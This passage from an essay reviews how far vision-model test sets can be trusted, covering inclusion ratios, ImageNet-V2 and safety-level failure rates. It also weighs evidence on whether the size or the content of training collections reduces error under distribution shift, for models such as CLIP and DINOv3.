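Goldman and Tsotsos go further and say that one must test on at least half of all possible images to be confident of measuring accuracy to within five percentage points. If there are 10^20 possible images, half is 5 × 10^19. They get the one-half figure by setting the correlation c at 0.1, which social scientists consider small. With half the population in the test set, the middle term of Meng's formula is 1. The largest possible σ is 0.5, so the error is at most 0.1 × 1 × 0.5, or five points.

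The calculation is right for a test set that contains half the population, but it says little about smaller ones, because a correlation of 0.1 is impossible when f is tiny. Measured accuracy can't exceed 100%, and this puts a ceiling on c. Goldman and Tsotsos themselves use the ceiling that Meng derived for a model with 50% accuracy. When f is below one half, it is

c² ≤ f/(1 − f).

(The ceiling differs at other accuracies. At 80%, for example, it is half as high for positive c and twice as high for negative c.) If the test set contains 1% of the population, c can be at most 0.1005, and it reaches that value only if the model gets every test image right. If the test set contains a billion images out of 10^20, c can be at most about 0.000003. Using 0.1 in that case would give an impossible error of about 1.6 million percentage points. Meng warns readers to check that any correlation they assume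 is possible.

Holding the inclusion ratio constant is more natural, since it describes how people collect images. Bradley and colleagues similarly assume that vaccinated and unvaccinated people's odds of responding differ by a fixed factor. If the inclusion ratio is constant and the test set is a small part of the population, c shrinks in proportion to √f, which cancels the growth of the middle term. In the example with 80% accuracy and a ratio of 2, c is about 0.22 × √f. A billion images out of 10^20 then give a correlation of 0.0000007 and an error of 8.9 points. With 10^30 possible images, c would be far smaller, but the error would still be 8.9 points.

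So the test set does not have to include half the population. For a model with 80% accuracy, any inclusion ratio between 0.75 and about 1.4 keeps the error within five percentage points, however small a part of the population the test set is. But Goldman and Tsotsos are right that taking more images in the same way does not reduce the error, and that a test set guarantees nothing if its users know nothing about how the images were selected, because it could consist entirely of images the model gets right.

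### What a limit on the inclusion ratio allows

Users often know something about the selection, and then they can infer something from the test set. Call the inclusion ratio k, and express accuracy as odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure. Selection multiplies successes by k relative to failures, so

measured odds of success = true odds of success × k.

In the example, the true odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Multiplying by 2 gives 8 to 1, which is an accuracy of 88.9%. Anyone who can justify an upper limit on k can reverse the calculation to get an upper limit on the true error. Suppose the measured error is 0.1%, or one failure for every 999 successes, and k is at most 10. Then the model fails at most 10 times for every 999 successes in deployment, an error rate of about 1%.

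| Measured error | True error if k is at most 2 | True error if k is at most 10 | True error if k is at most 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | up to 18% | up to 53% | up to 92% |
| 1% | up to 2.0% | up to 9.2% | up to 50% |
| 0.1% | up to 0.2% | up to 1.0% | up to 9.1% |

These limits leave out random variation, which is small for a large test set. They are useful when the measured error is well below what the application can tolerate. The basis for testing vision models on sets of this kind is an assumption about how the images were selected, which developers rarely state or defend. Goldman and Tsotsos therefore go too far in saying that such test sets have "no theoretical basis".

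A limit on k may be hard to defend, because k depends on the model as well as the collection. Suppose night scenes make up 10% of the images in deployment but only 1% of the test images, and a model errs on 1% of daytime images and half of night-time ones. Its measured error is 1.5% and its true error is 5.9%, so k, the ratio of true to measured error, is about 4. If its developers then reduce the daytime error to 0.1% and leave the night-time error alone, the measured error falls to 0.6% but the true error is still 5.1%. k rises to about 8.5 because the remaining errors are concentrated in night scenes, which are underrepresented in the collection. A limit of 5 would hold for the old model but not for the new one. If the collection had no night scenes and the model made no mistakes by day, the measured error would be zero and k would be infinite.

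If the developers in this example knew that a tenth of the images in deployment were taken at night, they could correct their estimate by giving each night image more weight. Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that such weighting can do much for images. It requires reliable outside figures for how common each condition is, and these seldom exist. It also cannot help with images that had no chance of entering the collection. They also expect that controlling for specific features will not reduce the bias substantially. Experiments with ImageNet give some idea of whether they are right.

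### Do collectors favour easy images?

An inclusion ratio of 2 matters mainly if ratios in real collections differ substantially from 1. The best evidence that they do comes from ImageNet-V2, a new test set that Recht and colleagues built by repeating ImageNet's procedure. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it, far more than random variation could explain.

Researchers had been adjusting their models to the old test set for years, so the drop in accuracy might have come from models fitting those particular images. Recht and colleagues found little sign of this. Recent models had had the most opportunity to benefit from such adjustment, yet they lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. The models also kept almost the same order, even though their accuracy differed by more than ten points between the two test sets. In this respect, ImageNet-V2 is an image counterpart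 to Reinhart and Tibshirani's state rankings.

The other possible cause was a difference in the images. A picture's selection frequency is the share of online workers who pick it when checking the candidate pictures for a category, and pictures with a high frequency tend to be clear, typical examples. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, removed wrongly labelled pictures from all three, and varied only the rule about selection frequency.

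| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies in ImageNet (the standard ImageNet-V2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten pictures with the highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed average accuracy by about 14 points. Going from 65% under the first rule to 79% under the last would about double a model's odds of success, as would an inclusion ratio of 2. A single step in cleaning a collection can therefore produce a ratio as large as the one in the example, and easy pictures could also have an advantage at other steps, from taking the photograph to ranking the search results.

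The table shows lower accuracy on the pictures chosen to match ImageNet's selection frequencies, even though they should have been about as easy as ImageNet's own. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the gap to noise in those frequencies, which Recht and colleagues had estimated from about ten workers per picture. Suppose eight of ten workers pick a certain photograph. If it comes from the raw Flickr pool, where many pictures are poor matches, its true frequency is probably below 0.8. If it comes from ImageNet, whose builders had already discarded the poor matches, its score is less likely to be too high by chance. When two pictures have the same score, the one from Flickr therefore tends to be harder.

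Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers. They measured average frequencies of 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the new set, compared with the 71% and 73% that Recht and colleagues had measured, so the new set was the harder one. After correcting for the difference and for the noise that remained with 40 workers, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that the average drop in accuracy was 3.6 points (±1.5) instead of 11.7 (±1.0). As a check, they repeated the original matching procedure with data from five workers per picture instead of ten, and the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts.

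This result cuts both ways for Goldman and Tsotsos. A skilled team set out to match a test set's difficulty and missed by enough to cost the models about eight points, which supports the view that small flaws in selection can have large effects. But adjusting for one well-measured feature then removed about 70% of the gap, so controlling for specific features can sometimes reduce bias a great deal. (The target in this case was ImageNet itself, for which the researchers could measure the feature directly. Developers usually have no such measurements for the places where people will use their system.)

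Selection frequency measures whether people agree on a label, which is only one kind of difficulty. Gutfreund, Katz and colleagues (2022) measured another in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*: how long people must see an image before they can name the object in it. People recognise some images after 17 milliseconds but need seconds for others. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) call this measure minimum viewing time in a fuller version under the same title. The team analysed 133,588 judgments and found that hard images are underrepresented in both ImageNet and ObjectNet, even though ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles. Models tended to be less accurate on images that took people longer to recognise.

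Collections are short of hard images, and models fail more often on hard images. These two findings describe the conditions for an inclusion ratio above 1, but they don't establish how large the ratio is. Estimating that also requires knowing how common hard images are where the system will work. A camera in a tidy warehouse may capture far fewer of them than one on a delivery robot in the rain.

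### Very low failure rates

Goldman and Tsotsos are mainly concerned with safety. They say that deep learning can be extremely useful where safety is not critical, and they limit their argument to cases in which somebody must demonstrate that a failure rate is below a set threshold. Those thresholds can be very low. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, groups safety-related parts into four levels. At the strictest level, a part in continuous use may fail at most once in 100 million hours. Goldman and Tsotsos compare this with the best ImageNet classifiers, which leave the right answer out of their top five guesses about once in 100 images.

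A random test set would have to be very large to demonstrate such a rate, even for a model that made no mistakes on it. If the true failure rate per image is q, the probability that n random images produce no failures is (1 − q)^n. To rule out a rate of q or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln(20)/q, or about 3/q.

Supporting a claimed failure rate of 10^-8 per image takes about 3 × 10^8 images without a failure, roughly as many as JFT-300M contains. If there is one failure, it takes about 4.7 × 10^8. Size does matter here, because a small test set could not support the claim however carefully its builders had sampled it.

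Without random sampling, the test set has to be larger still. If the inclusion ratio is at most 10, the measured rate has to be below 10^-9 to guarantee a true rate below 10^-8, and showing that takes 3 × 10^9 images without a failure. The labels would also have to be far better than those of existing collections. Even if only one label in a thousand were wrong, a test set of 3 × 10^8 images would have 300,000 wrong labels, and a handful of real failures would be very hard to find among them.

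The official limit is also per hour, not per image. One car would need about 34,000 years of non-stop driving to complete 300 million hours without a failure, and 100,000 cars would need about four months. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 in an hour, so if every misread image counted as a failure, the permitted error rate per image would be about 10^-13. A car can combine many images and other sensors before it acts, so that rate is much too strict for most systems, and an error rate per image does not translate directly into a failure rate for the car.

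For equipment that people use only occasionally, the same standard sets its limits per use, and the strictest is 10^-4. If each use involves one image, about 30,000 random images without a failure would be enough, fewer than ImageNet's validation set contains. With an inclusion ratio of at most 10, about 300,000 would be needed. That many images are easy to obtain, but justifying the limit on the ratio is difficult. Goldman and Tsotsos would rather have evaluators examine how a model reaches its decisions than rely on its accuracy.

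## The case that larger collections reduce error in new conditions

A test set that misstates error rates can still rank models correctly. On shifted test sets, models trained on larger collections have mostly made fewer mistakes, often far fewer. The contrast is starkest on ImageNet-A, where a newly trained ResNet-50 classifies about 2% of the photographs correctly. In 2025, a model that Meta trained on billions of images and captions classified 89% correctly.

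### How more images could help

Larger collections can reduce error partly because they include more examples of rare conditions. Suppose a network needs about 100 examples of a condition, such as thick fog, before it performs well in it. A random collection of a million images would provide enough examples of any condition that appears in at least one image in 10,000, and a billion images would provide enough for conditions as rare as one in ten million. If each tenfold range of rarity accounts for a similar share of the images the network processes in use, each tenfold increase in collection size would remove a similar number of errors.

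More images can also help a network learn which cues are accidental. Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks associated snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. If 2% of the shovel pictures in some source show no snow, a collection with 50 of them has a 36% chance of containing no exceptions. Without exceptions, a network would have no examples showing that the shovel matters and the snow doesn't. A collection with 100,000 shovel pictures would have about 2,000 exceptions. Snow would still appear in 98% of the pictures, so the network might still rely on it, but it would have many mistakes to learn from. Adding pictures from a new source, such as gardening websites, would make snow less common among the shovel pictures.

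Finally, a network that learns to sort varied images may learn more general features, such as parts and outlines that many objects share. Developers rely on this when they pre-train a network on a large collection and then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller collection for a particular task. Most of the evidence on collection size comes from networks trained this way.

### From 10 million images to 300 million

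In 2017, Sun and colleagues drew random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images from JFT-300M. They pre-trained a ResNet-101 network on each subset and on the full collection, then trained each network to locate objects in COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Average precision grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images:

average precision ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n).

Here n is the number of pre-training images, and a and b are constants. On such a curve, going from 10 million to 100 million images adds as much as going from 30 million to 300 million, which takes three times as many new images. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern when the task was to label every pixel in a picture.

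Pre-training on the full collection instead of ImageNet raised average precision from 34.3 to 36.7 on COCO and from 76.3 to 81.4 on PASCAL (by a more lenient measure). Larger networks benefited more, with a gain on COCO of about 3 points for a network with 152 layers and 1.9 for one with 50.

Random subsets keep the source and mix of images the same, so this experiment comes close to isolating size. But Sun and colleagues evaluated each network after four passes through its subset, so the networks with more images also trained for longer. With the full collection, longer training raised average precision on their COCO validation images from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.8 after four. A network pre-trained on ImageNet for 150 passes scored 34.5, so most of the advantage over ImageNet appeared only with the longer training.

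In one of their side experiments, a network pre-trained on 30 million JFT images scored 31.9, lower than the ImageNet network, even though it had over 20 times as many images. This counts against the view that bigger is better, but JFT's noisier labels and the smaller number of passes through the data may explain it. Sun and colleagues also suspected that they were underestimating the value of data, because they had based their training settings on experience with about a million images.

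These experiments suggest that larger collections produce more useful features, but they don't directly test new conditions, because every network had further training on images from the same collection as the test images.

### A tenfold increase on ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that differ from the training images. A ResNet-50 trained on the usual 1.28 million ImageNet images classified 2.2% of them correctly. Accuracy rose to 11.4% when the network was first pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with about 14 million images, and then fine-tuned on the usual set. The team estimated that people get about 90% right. Changing the network's design helped more than adding data. A 152-layer network with redesigned building blocks reached 22.4% without the extra images, and the team called better designs a promising path.

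Two of their other attempts failed. Pre-training on a large collection of scenes gave 1.6% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 6,000 photographs, 80% of ImageNet-A, left accuracy on the remaining 20% below 2%. The mistakes seem to have had too many different causes for a few thousand examples to fix, even examples from the same dataset.

A much larger increase in training images produced a very different result. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, compared two networks with the same design, ResNeXt-101. Facebook pre-trained one on about a billion Instagram images with noisy labels and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. The other was trained only on ImageNet. On the shifted test, ImageNet-A, the pre-trained network had an accuracy of 45.4%, compared with 10.2% for the other. The gap was much smaller on the standard ImageNet test, where they scored 82.2% and 79.3%.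 The extra images therefore cut error by 39% on ImageNet-A and by 14% on the standard test.

A billion images is nearly 800 times the size of ImageNet, so the gain of 35 points comes to about 12 for each tenfold increase, close to the nine points that Hendrycks and colleagues found disappointing. The comparison is loose because the networks and sources differ, but it suggests that modest gains can add up when a collection can grow tenfold several times.

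Network size mattered here too. The largest of Facebook's networks, pre-trained on the same billion images, reached 61.0%.

Orhan reasonably attributes the difference between the two matched networks to their training data, but the datasets differed in kind as well as size, because Instagram pictures are different from those in ImageNet. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, a 2021 paper, adds that images collected from the internet may have a similar origin to those in ImageNet-A.

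Orhan also tested whether the extra images had made the network less dependent on surface texture, which can be misleading. He used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The ImageNet network classified them by shape 25.9% of the time, its Instagram counterpart 39.1%, and the largest Instagram network 42.8%. Training on a billion images weakened the preference for texture, but even the largest network used shape far less often than people, who did so 95.9% of the time in an earlier experiment.

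### Separating the number of images from everything else

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2021) separately varied the number of images, the length of training and the size of the network. They trained a ResNet-50 and a deeper network three times as wide on subsets of ImageNet-21K containing between about 1 million and 13 million images, using several training lengths for each subset. They then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet and evaluated them on several shifted test sets, including ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 and frames from videos.

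The larger network's error was 20–30% lower when it was trained on all 13 million images, with ten times as many training steps, than when it was trained on the smallest subset for the shortest time. For example, an error rate of 60% would fall to between 42% and 48%. The reductions were smallest on a set of YouTube video frames.

Part of that improvement came from the longer training, but more images always helped when the length of training was fixed. Extra training also could not replace extra images. When the network had fewer than the full 13 million, the longest training gave worse results than training for less than half as long, probably because the network began to memorise its training set.

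The larger network made 5–20% fewer errors than the smaller one, and its advantage generally grew with the number of images. A small network may lack the capacity to use extra data, which may be why the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested improved so little with ten times as many images.

To see what the networks had gained, Djolonga and colleagues made more than 600,000 pictures by pasting 614 objects cut from photographs onto plain natural backgrounds and systematically varying the objects' position, size and angle. As the training set grew, accuracy became more even across positions, sizes and angles, especially for the larger network. The improvement was greatest for objects that filled only 10–20% of the picture.

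These results are relevant to the counting argument because position, size and angle are among the settings that make the number of possible images so large. The networks were trained on far fewer than all the combinations of object, position and background, yet adding more ordinary photographs made them less sensitive to an object's position. But ordinary photographs already show objects in many positions and at many sizes, so the training set at least partly covered the conditions that the pasted pictures tested.

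This is the cleanest evidence that dataset size itself reduces error on shifted images. It covers only a tenfold range of sizes, and Djolonga and colleagues report that even their best networks still performed substantially worse on shifted images.

### CLIP against an ImageNet model of equal accuracy

Radford and colleagues extended the comparison to a much larger collection, the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP. Their best CLIP model and a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet both classified 76.2% of the standard ImageNet test images correctly.

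| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

Because the two models have the same standard accuracy, CLIP's lead over the ResNet-101 on each shifted test is also its lead in effective robustness. That lead ranges from about 6 points on ImageNet-V2 to 74 on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A figure overstates CLIP's advantage, because ImageNet-A's makers filtered its photographs with a shallower version of the ResNet-101. On ObjectNet, which wasn't filtered this way, CLIP still had a lower error than the ResNet-101 (28% compared with 67%).

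CLIP differed from the ResNet in the size of its training set, but also in its kind of network, its use of captions in training, and the source of its images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022) attributes CLIP's robustness to the training images rather than the captions.

OpenAI's *CLIP*, a public summary of the work, suggests another cause, which is that ordinary models "cheat" by training specifically for the ImageNet test. To check this, OpenAI trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features, using ImageNet's labelled images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven shifted test sets did not improve. The extra training therefore lowered CLIP's effective robustness but hardly changed its error on shifted images.

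OpenAI also reported where CLIP did badly. CLIP correctly read 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test, while people read 99.75%. OpenAI gives this as an example of poor generalisation to images that the training data did not cover. When asked how close the nearest car in a photograph was, CLIP did only slightly better than guessing. That failure probably has more to do with what captions describe, since there is no shortage of cars on the web.

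*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, from 2024, found that CLIP's advantage over standard models was mostly limited to natural shifts, meaning changes in real images rather than computer-made alterations.

### Scores in 2025

By 2025, several models had overtaken CLIP. The table gives results from *DINOv3* (2025), which froze each network, trained only a simple final classifier on ImageNet, and then tested the combined model on the shifted test sets.

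| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 81.6% | 71.9% | 80.2% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 71.8% | 78.6% | 84.6% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 71.3% | 79.0% | 86.9% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 65.4% | 66.4% | 81.7% |
| ViT-22B | 89.5% | 83.2% | not given | 74.3% | 83.8% |

Meta's Perception Encoder and Google's SigLIP 2 learn by matching images to text, as CLIP does. Each processed more than 40 billion image-text pairs in training, counting repeats. DINOv3 and its predecessor DINOv2 learn from images alone. ViT-22B learned from 3 to 4 billion labelled images in Google's JFT collection. Its scores come from a slightly different procedure.

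These models do well without the extra classifier too. *Perception Encoder* (2025) gives an average score of 86.6 for zero-shot robustness on ImageNet tests.

The improvement extends to object detection. A detector built on DINOv3 had an average precision of 65.6 on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O, which contains the same kinds of objects under six types of distribution shift. The best earlier detector in the comparison scored 64.0 on COCO-O.

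Perception Encoder's 89% on ImageNet-A is close to the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people, but it doesn't show that the model classifies images as reliably as a person. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so the score shows that newer models have largely overcome that older network's weaknesses. Newer models may have weaknesses of their own, and a team that filtered new photographs against Perception Encoder in the same way could build a test on which it scored close to zero. On tests that no model helped to select, the best of the three leading models still gets about 20% of ObjectNet's photographs and 28% of the sketches wrong.

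Models with similar scores on natural photographs can also differ on altered ones. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise, fog and other effects to ordinary ImageNet pictures. DINOv3 has an error score of 19.6 on it and SigLIP 2 has 30.0, although SigLIP 2 does slightly better on the unaltered pictures.

### What else changed as collections grew

The record since 2019 is much weaker evidence for size because other things changed too. DINOv3 scores almost 13 points higher than DINOv2 on ObjectNet, but it also has six times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), a revised training method and a new image collection. No one can tell from the two scores how much of the gain came from having more images.

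Greater scale doesn't always reduce error in these comparisons. Web-DINO is about as large as DINOv3 and was trained on uncurated images, which its developers had not selected for variety or usefulness. It scores 71.6% on ImageNet-A, ten points below the much smaller DINOv2, but scores three points above DINOv2 on ObjectNet.

*DINOv3* did test the choice of data separately. It started with about 17 billion Instagram images, used software to pick out 1.7 billion that covered different subjects more evenly, then added other selected images and some public collections. In short training runs, a network trained on the smaller final mixture scored 72.8% on ObjectNet, and one trained on the raw pool scored 70.3%. But the runs lasted 200,000 steps, or about 820 million images at *DINOv3*'s usual 4,096 per step, so the second network could have seen only a small part of the raw pool. The runs therefore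 compared two mixes of images and did not test what the rest of the raw pool might have added with enough training.

Djolonga and colleagues avoided these problems by changing one factor at a time. Sun and colleagues avoided most of them by taking random subsets of one collection, and Wang and colleagues did the same with their 100 billion web images. Orhan's matched pair had the same network design but different image sources. CLIP and the ResNet-101 it was compared with differed in both.

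*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) looked at more than 200 models and counted one as robust if it was at least 75% accurate on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy on shifted images. Every model that passed on natural shifts had learned from images paired with text, had at least 400 million training examples, used a large network and had trained for a long time. Because these four features always appeared together in the models that passed, the results don't show how much each one contributes. No model passed on artificial shifts such as blur and noise.

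One pair of models in the survey does separate dataset size from other factors, but the result counts against the view that larger collections reduce error in new conditions. SEER, a Meta model trained on a billion images without text, was 85.8% accurate on ImageNet and kept 68% of that accuracy under natural shifts. CLIP, trained on fewer than half as many images, was 75.5% accurate on ImageNet and kept 94%.

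## The case that content matters more than the number of images

Something other than dataset size must have helped CLIP keep more of its accuracy than SEER, and several research groups have investigated whether it was the captions, the training method or the source of the images. Most concluded that it was the source of the images, and that a larger dataset makes a model more robust mainly when it adds kinds of images that the smaller one lacked.

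### More than 200 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. Seven of these were natural shifts, such as ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and frames from videos, and most of the others were artificial, such as blur or noise. Eighty-six of the models used some technique meant to resist shifts, and 30 were trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet training set.

Training on more diverse data was the only approach that increased effective robustness on several of the natural shifts. Effective robustness is accuracy on shifted images beyond what a model's standard accuracy predicts. On ImageNet-V2, the gains were small and did not increase with the number of images.

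| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes, under 14 million images | +2.1 points |
| ResNeXt | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million JFT images | +1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | 300 million JFT images | −0.2 points |

Several models, including the ResNet-101 in the last row, had at least 100 times as much data as ImageNet provides and gained no robustness from it. But EfficientNet-L2, a different network trained with a method called self-training, did gain from the same JFT images, so the data can't be the only factor. On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and toys, extra data added as much as 29 points, though not for every model.

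To test size alone, Taori and colleagues trained networks on a half, a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of ImageNet. Networks trained on fewer images were less accurate, but their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was the same. Cutting the number of classes from 500 to 125 did not change effective robustness either. They tested size only on subsets of ImageNet, however, and acknowledge that it might start to matter in much larger collections.

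These results are compatible with the large falls in error in the previous section. The source of the images seems to determine the line that relates a model's standard accuracy to its accuracy on shifted images. The number of images affects how far along that line the model gets, and so its error rate on shifted images.

### What made CLIP robust

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness.

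| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Captions in training | The same network, trained on the same pictures with captions or with class labels | None |
| Wording of the class descriptions at test time | More than 100 variations | None beyond what lower accuracy explains |
| Training by matching pairs | Networks trained this way on ImageNet pictures alone | Little or none |
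| Number of images | Earlier experiments with random subsets | None |
| Source of the images | Flickr pictures from YFCC in place of ImageNet | Large |

The experiment on captions needed images with both captions and class labels, so the team recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had written for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one ResNet-50 on the images and text using CLIP's method, and another as an ordinary classifier on the same images and their labels. The two networks were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Giving the first network a language component that OpenAI had already trained on 400 million image-text pairs made it more accurate but no more robust.

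Fang and colleagues then tried the reverse, keeping a source of pictures that makes CLIP robust but removing nearly all the text. They trained a network on about 15 million pictures from YFCC to recognise altered copies of the same picture, which requires no captions. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose text mentioned exactly one ImageNet class. The network classified 35.7% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly and averaged 18.8% on shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all 15 million pictures with their captions. They conclude that captions help indirectly, by letting developers gather varied pictures without labelling them.

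The evidence on captions is strong, since the two networks learned from the same pictures. The evidence against the importance of size is weaker, because it comes from shrinking one source and concerns only effective robustness. Both YFCC models got fewer than one in five shifted images right, while the ordinary ResNet-101 in the CLIP comparison averaged about one in three across five shifted tests, despite having almost no effective robustness. The YFCC models' better source had raised their accuracy on shifted images relative to their accuracy on standard ones, but with 15 million training images, both remained low.

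### Mixing sources

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared six web sources by training CLIP models on 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each. The relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was the same for all six sources. On the other tests the sources differed, and none was best on all of them. Stock photographs from Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and pictures from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

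The team mixed 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, and the resulting models fell on a line between the lines for the two sources. Models trained on all 30 million pairs stayed on that line. Doubling the better collection by adding the other source would therefore have reduced effective robustness, although the extra images could still have reduced error by moving the model along its new line.

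The mixture was more varied than either of its parts, but it did no better than the better part. This counts against the idea that variety alone makes models robust. How closely the training images resemble the test images may be a better explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues also derived the pattern mathematically for a simple problem with two classes, in which a model weighs up many noisy features. In their model,

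z(shifted accuracy) ≈ k × z(standard accuracy).

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(98%) is about 2. The slope k depends on how hard the two tests are and how similar the training source is to each, but not on the number of training images.

If k is 0.5, a model with 84% standard accuracy gets 69% of the shifted images right. If more images from the same source raise its standard accuracy to 98%, its shifted accuracy rises to 84%, which halves its error on shifted images. With a source whose k is 0.8, a model with 84% standard accuracy would already get 79% of the shifted images right. If a source has nothing useful in common with the shifted test, k is zero and shifted accuracy stays at 50%, the same as guessing, however many images the developers add. Mixing two sources gives a k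 between theirs.

Real networks are much more complicated, and these experiments used at most 30 million pairs. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that other developers found that models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer fall on the same line as OpenAI's CLIP models, which were trained on 400 million. If that is right, the source of CLIP's images explains which line it falls on, and the much larger number of images, along with larger networks, helps explain why it is so much further along it.

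### A study in which quantity mattered more

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They pre-trained networks on various collections, fine-tuned them all on about 129,000 wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and tested them on photographs from cameras in other places. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet were known to be more robust on this test than networks trained only on the wildlife photographs, and the team wanted to know which property of ImageNet was responsible.

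- **Number of images.** Smaller pre-training sets made the networks less robust. With 5,000 images, pre-training had almost no effect, while 25,000 were enough for a noticeable gain.
- **Classes or images per class.** With the total fixed at 60,000 images, having four times as many classes was no better than having four times as many images in each class.
- **Variety within a class.** The team grouped ImageNet's classes into 16 broad ones and filled each from 12, eight or four of the original classes, again keeping the total fixed. Robustness didn't change.
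- **Subject.** Pre-training on objects worked as well as pre-training on animals, even though the task was to recognise animals.
- **Detail of the labels.** Merging 1,000 classes into 232 reduced robustness slightly, and merging them into five reduced it further, but the networks were still more robust than those without pre-training.

Quantity was therefore the main factor, but content mattered when the images were very different from photographs. Computer-generated fractal patterns helped much less than photographs, even with ten times as many images. The benefit of quantity also seems to stop at some point, because OpenAI's CLIP models, pre-trained on 400 million image-text pairs, fell on the same line after fine-tuning as networks pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images.

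Fine-tuning probably explains much of the disagreement with Fang and Nguyen's teams, who tested CLIP without it. Once every network has been trained on the same 129,000 wildlife photographs, its earlier training images may matter less. The result may also be specific to this task. Ramanujan and colleagues note that on a collection of satellite images, pre-training did not give networks a better line.

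Feuer and Hegde (2023), in *Exploring Dataset-Scale Indicators of Data Quality*, found that the choice between more classes and more images per class does matter when the test is ImageNet itself. For networks tested on 100 ImageNet classes, adding images of classes outside the test raised standard accuracy more than adding images of those 100 did.

| Training images | Standard accuracy | Average on four shifted tests |
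|---|---|---|
| 125,000 pictures of the 100 classes | 85.3% | 40.6% |
| About 1 million, including fractal patterns | 85.4% | 40.2% |
| 1.3 million, including other ImageNet classes | 90.7% | 46.8% |
| 1.2 million, including classes from OpenImages | 91.5% | 50.2% |

These figures are plain accuracies, so they directly show the change in error. Adding the fractals made the collection roughly eight times larger but did not improve the network. Adding a similar number of photographs from OpenImages, another labelled collection, reduced its errors on shifted images by about a sixth.

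### Keeping fewer images

If content matters more than number, a model trained on a well-chosen part of a collection should sometimes outperform one trained on the whole. *DataComp* (2023) set up a competition to find such parts. Entrants choose from a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and the organisers' code trains a CLIP model on each selection, which is then scored on 38 test sets. A model trained on the organisers' own selection, DataComp-1B, reached 79.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, 3.7 percentage points above OpenAI's CLIP with the same training procedure and computing power. This comparison does not isolate the effect of selection, because DataComp-1B also has more than twice as many pairs as OpenAI's collection.

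*InfCLIP* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it tests parts of a collection against the whole. Models trained on the best 10–20% of the 12 million pairs beat a model trained on all of them, both on ImageNet and on the average of six shifted versions of ImageNet. The method scores each pair by its estimated influence on performance on a target set, in this case ImageNet, so developers who use it must already have images that resemble the ones they care about.

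Selecting images can also improve results on one test without improving them in general. In *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025), keeping a quarter of DataComp's smallest pool raised accuracy on ImageNet by 5 to 8 points, but the average over all 38 tests barely changed. Some of the benefit of selection also has little to do with variety. Many web captions do not match their pictures, and *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that removing mismatched pairs helps.

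### How new images can raise error

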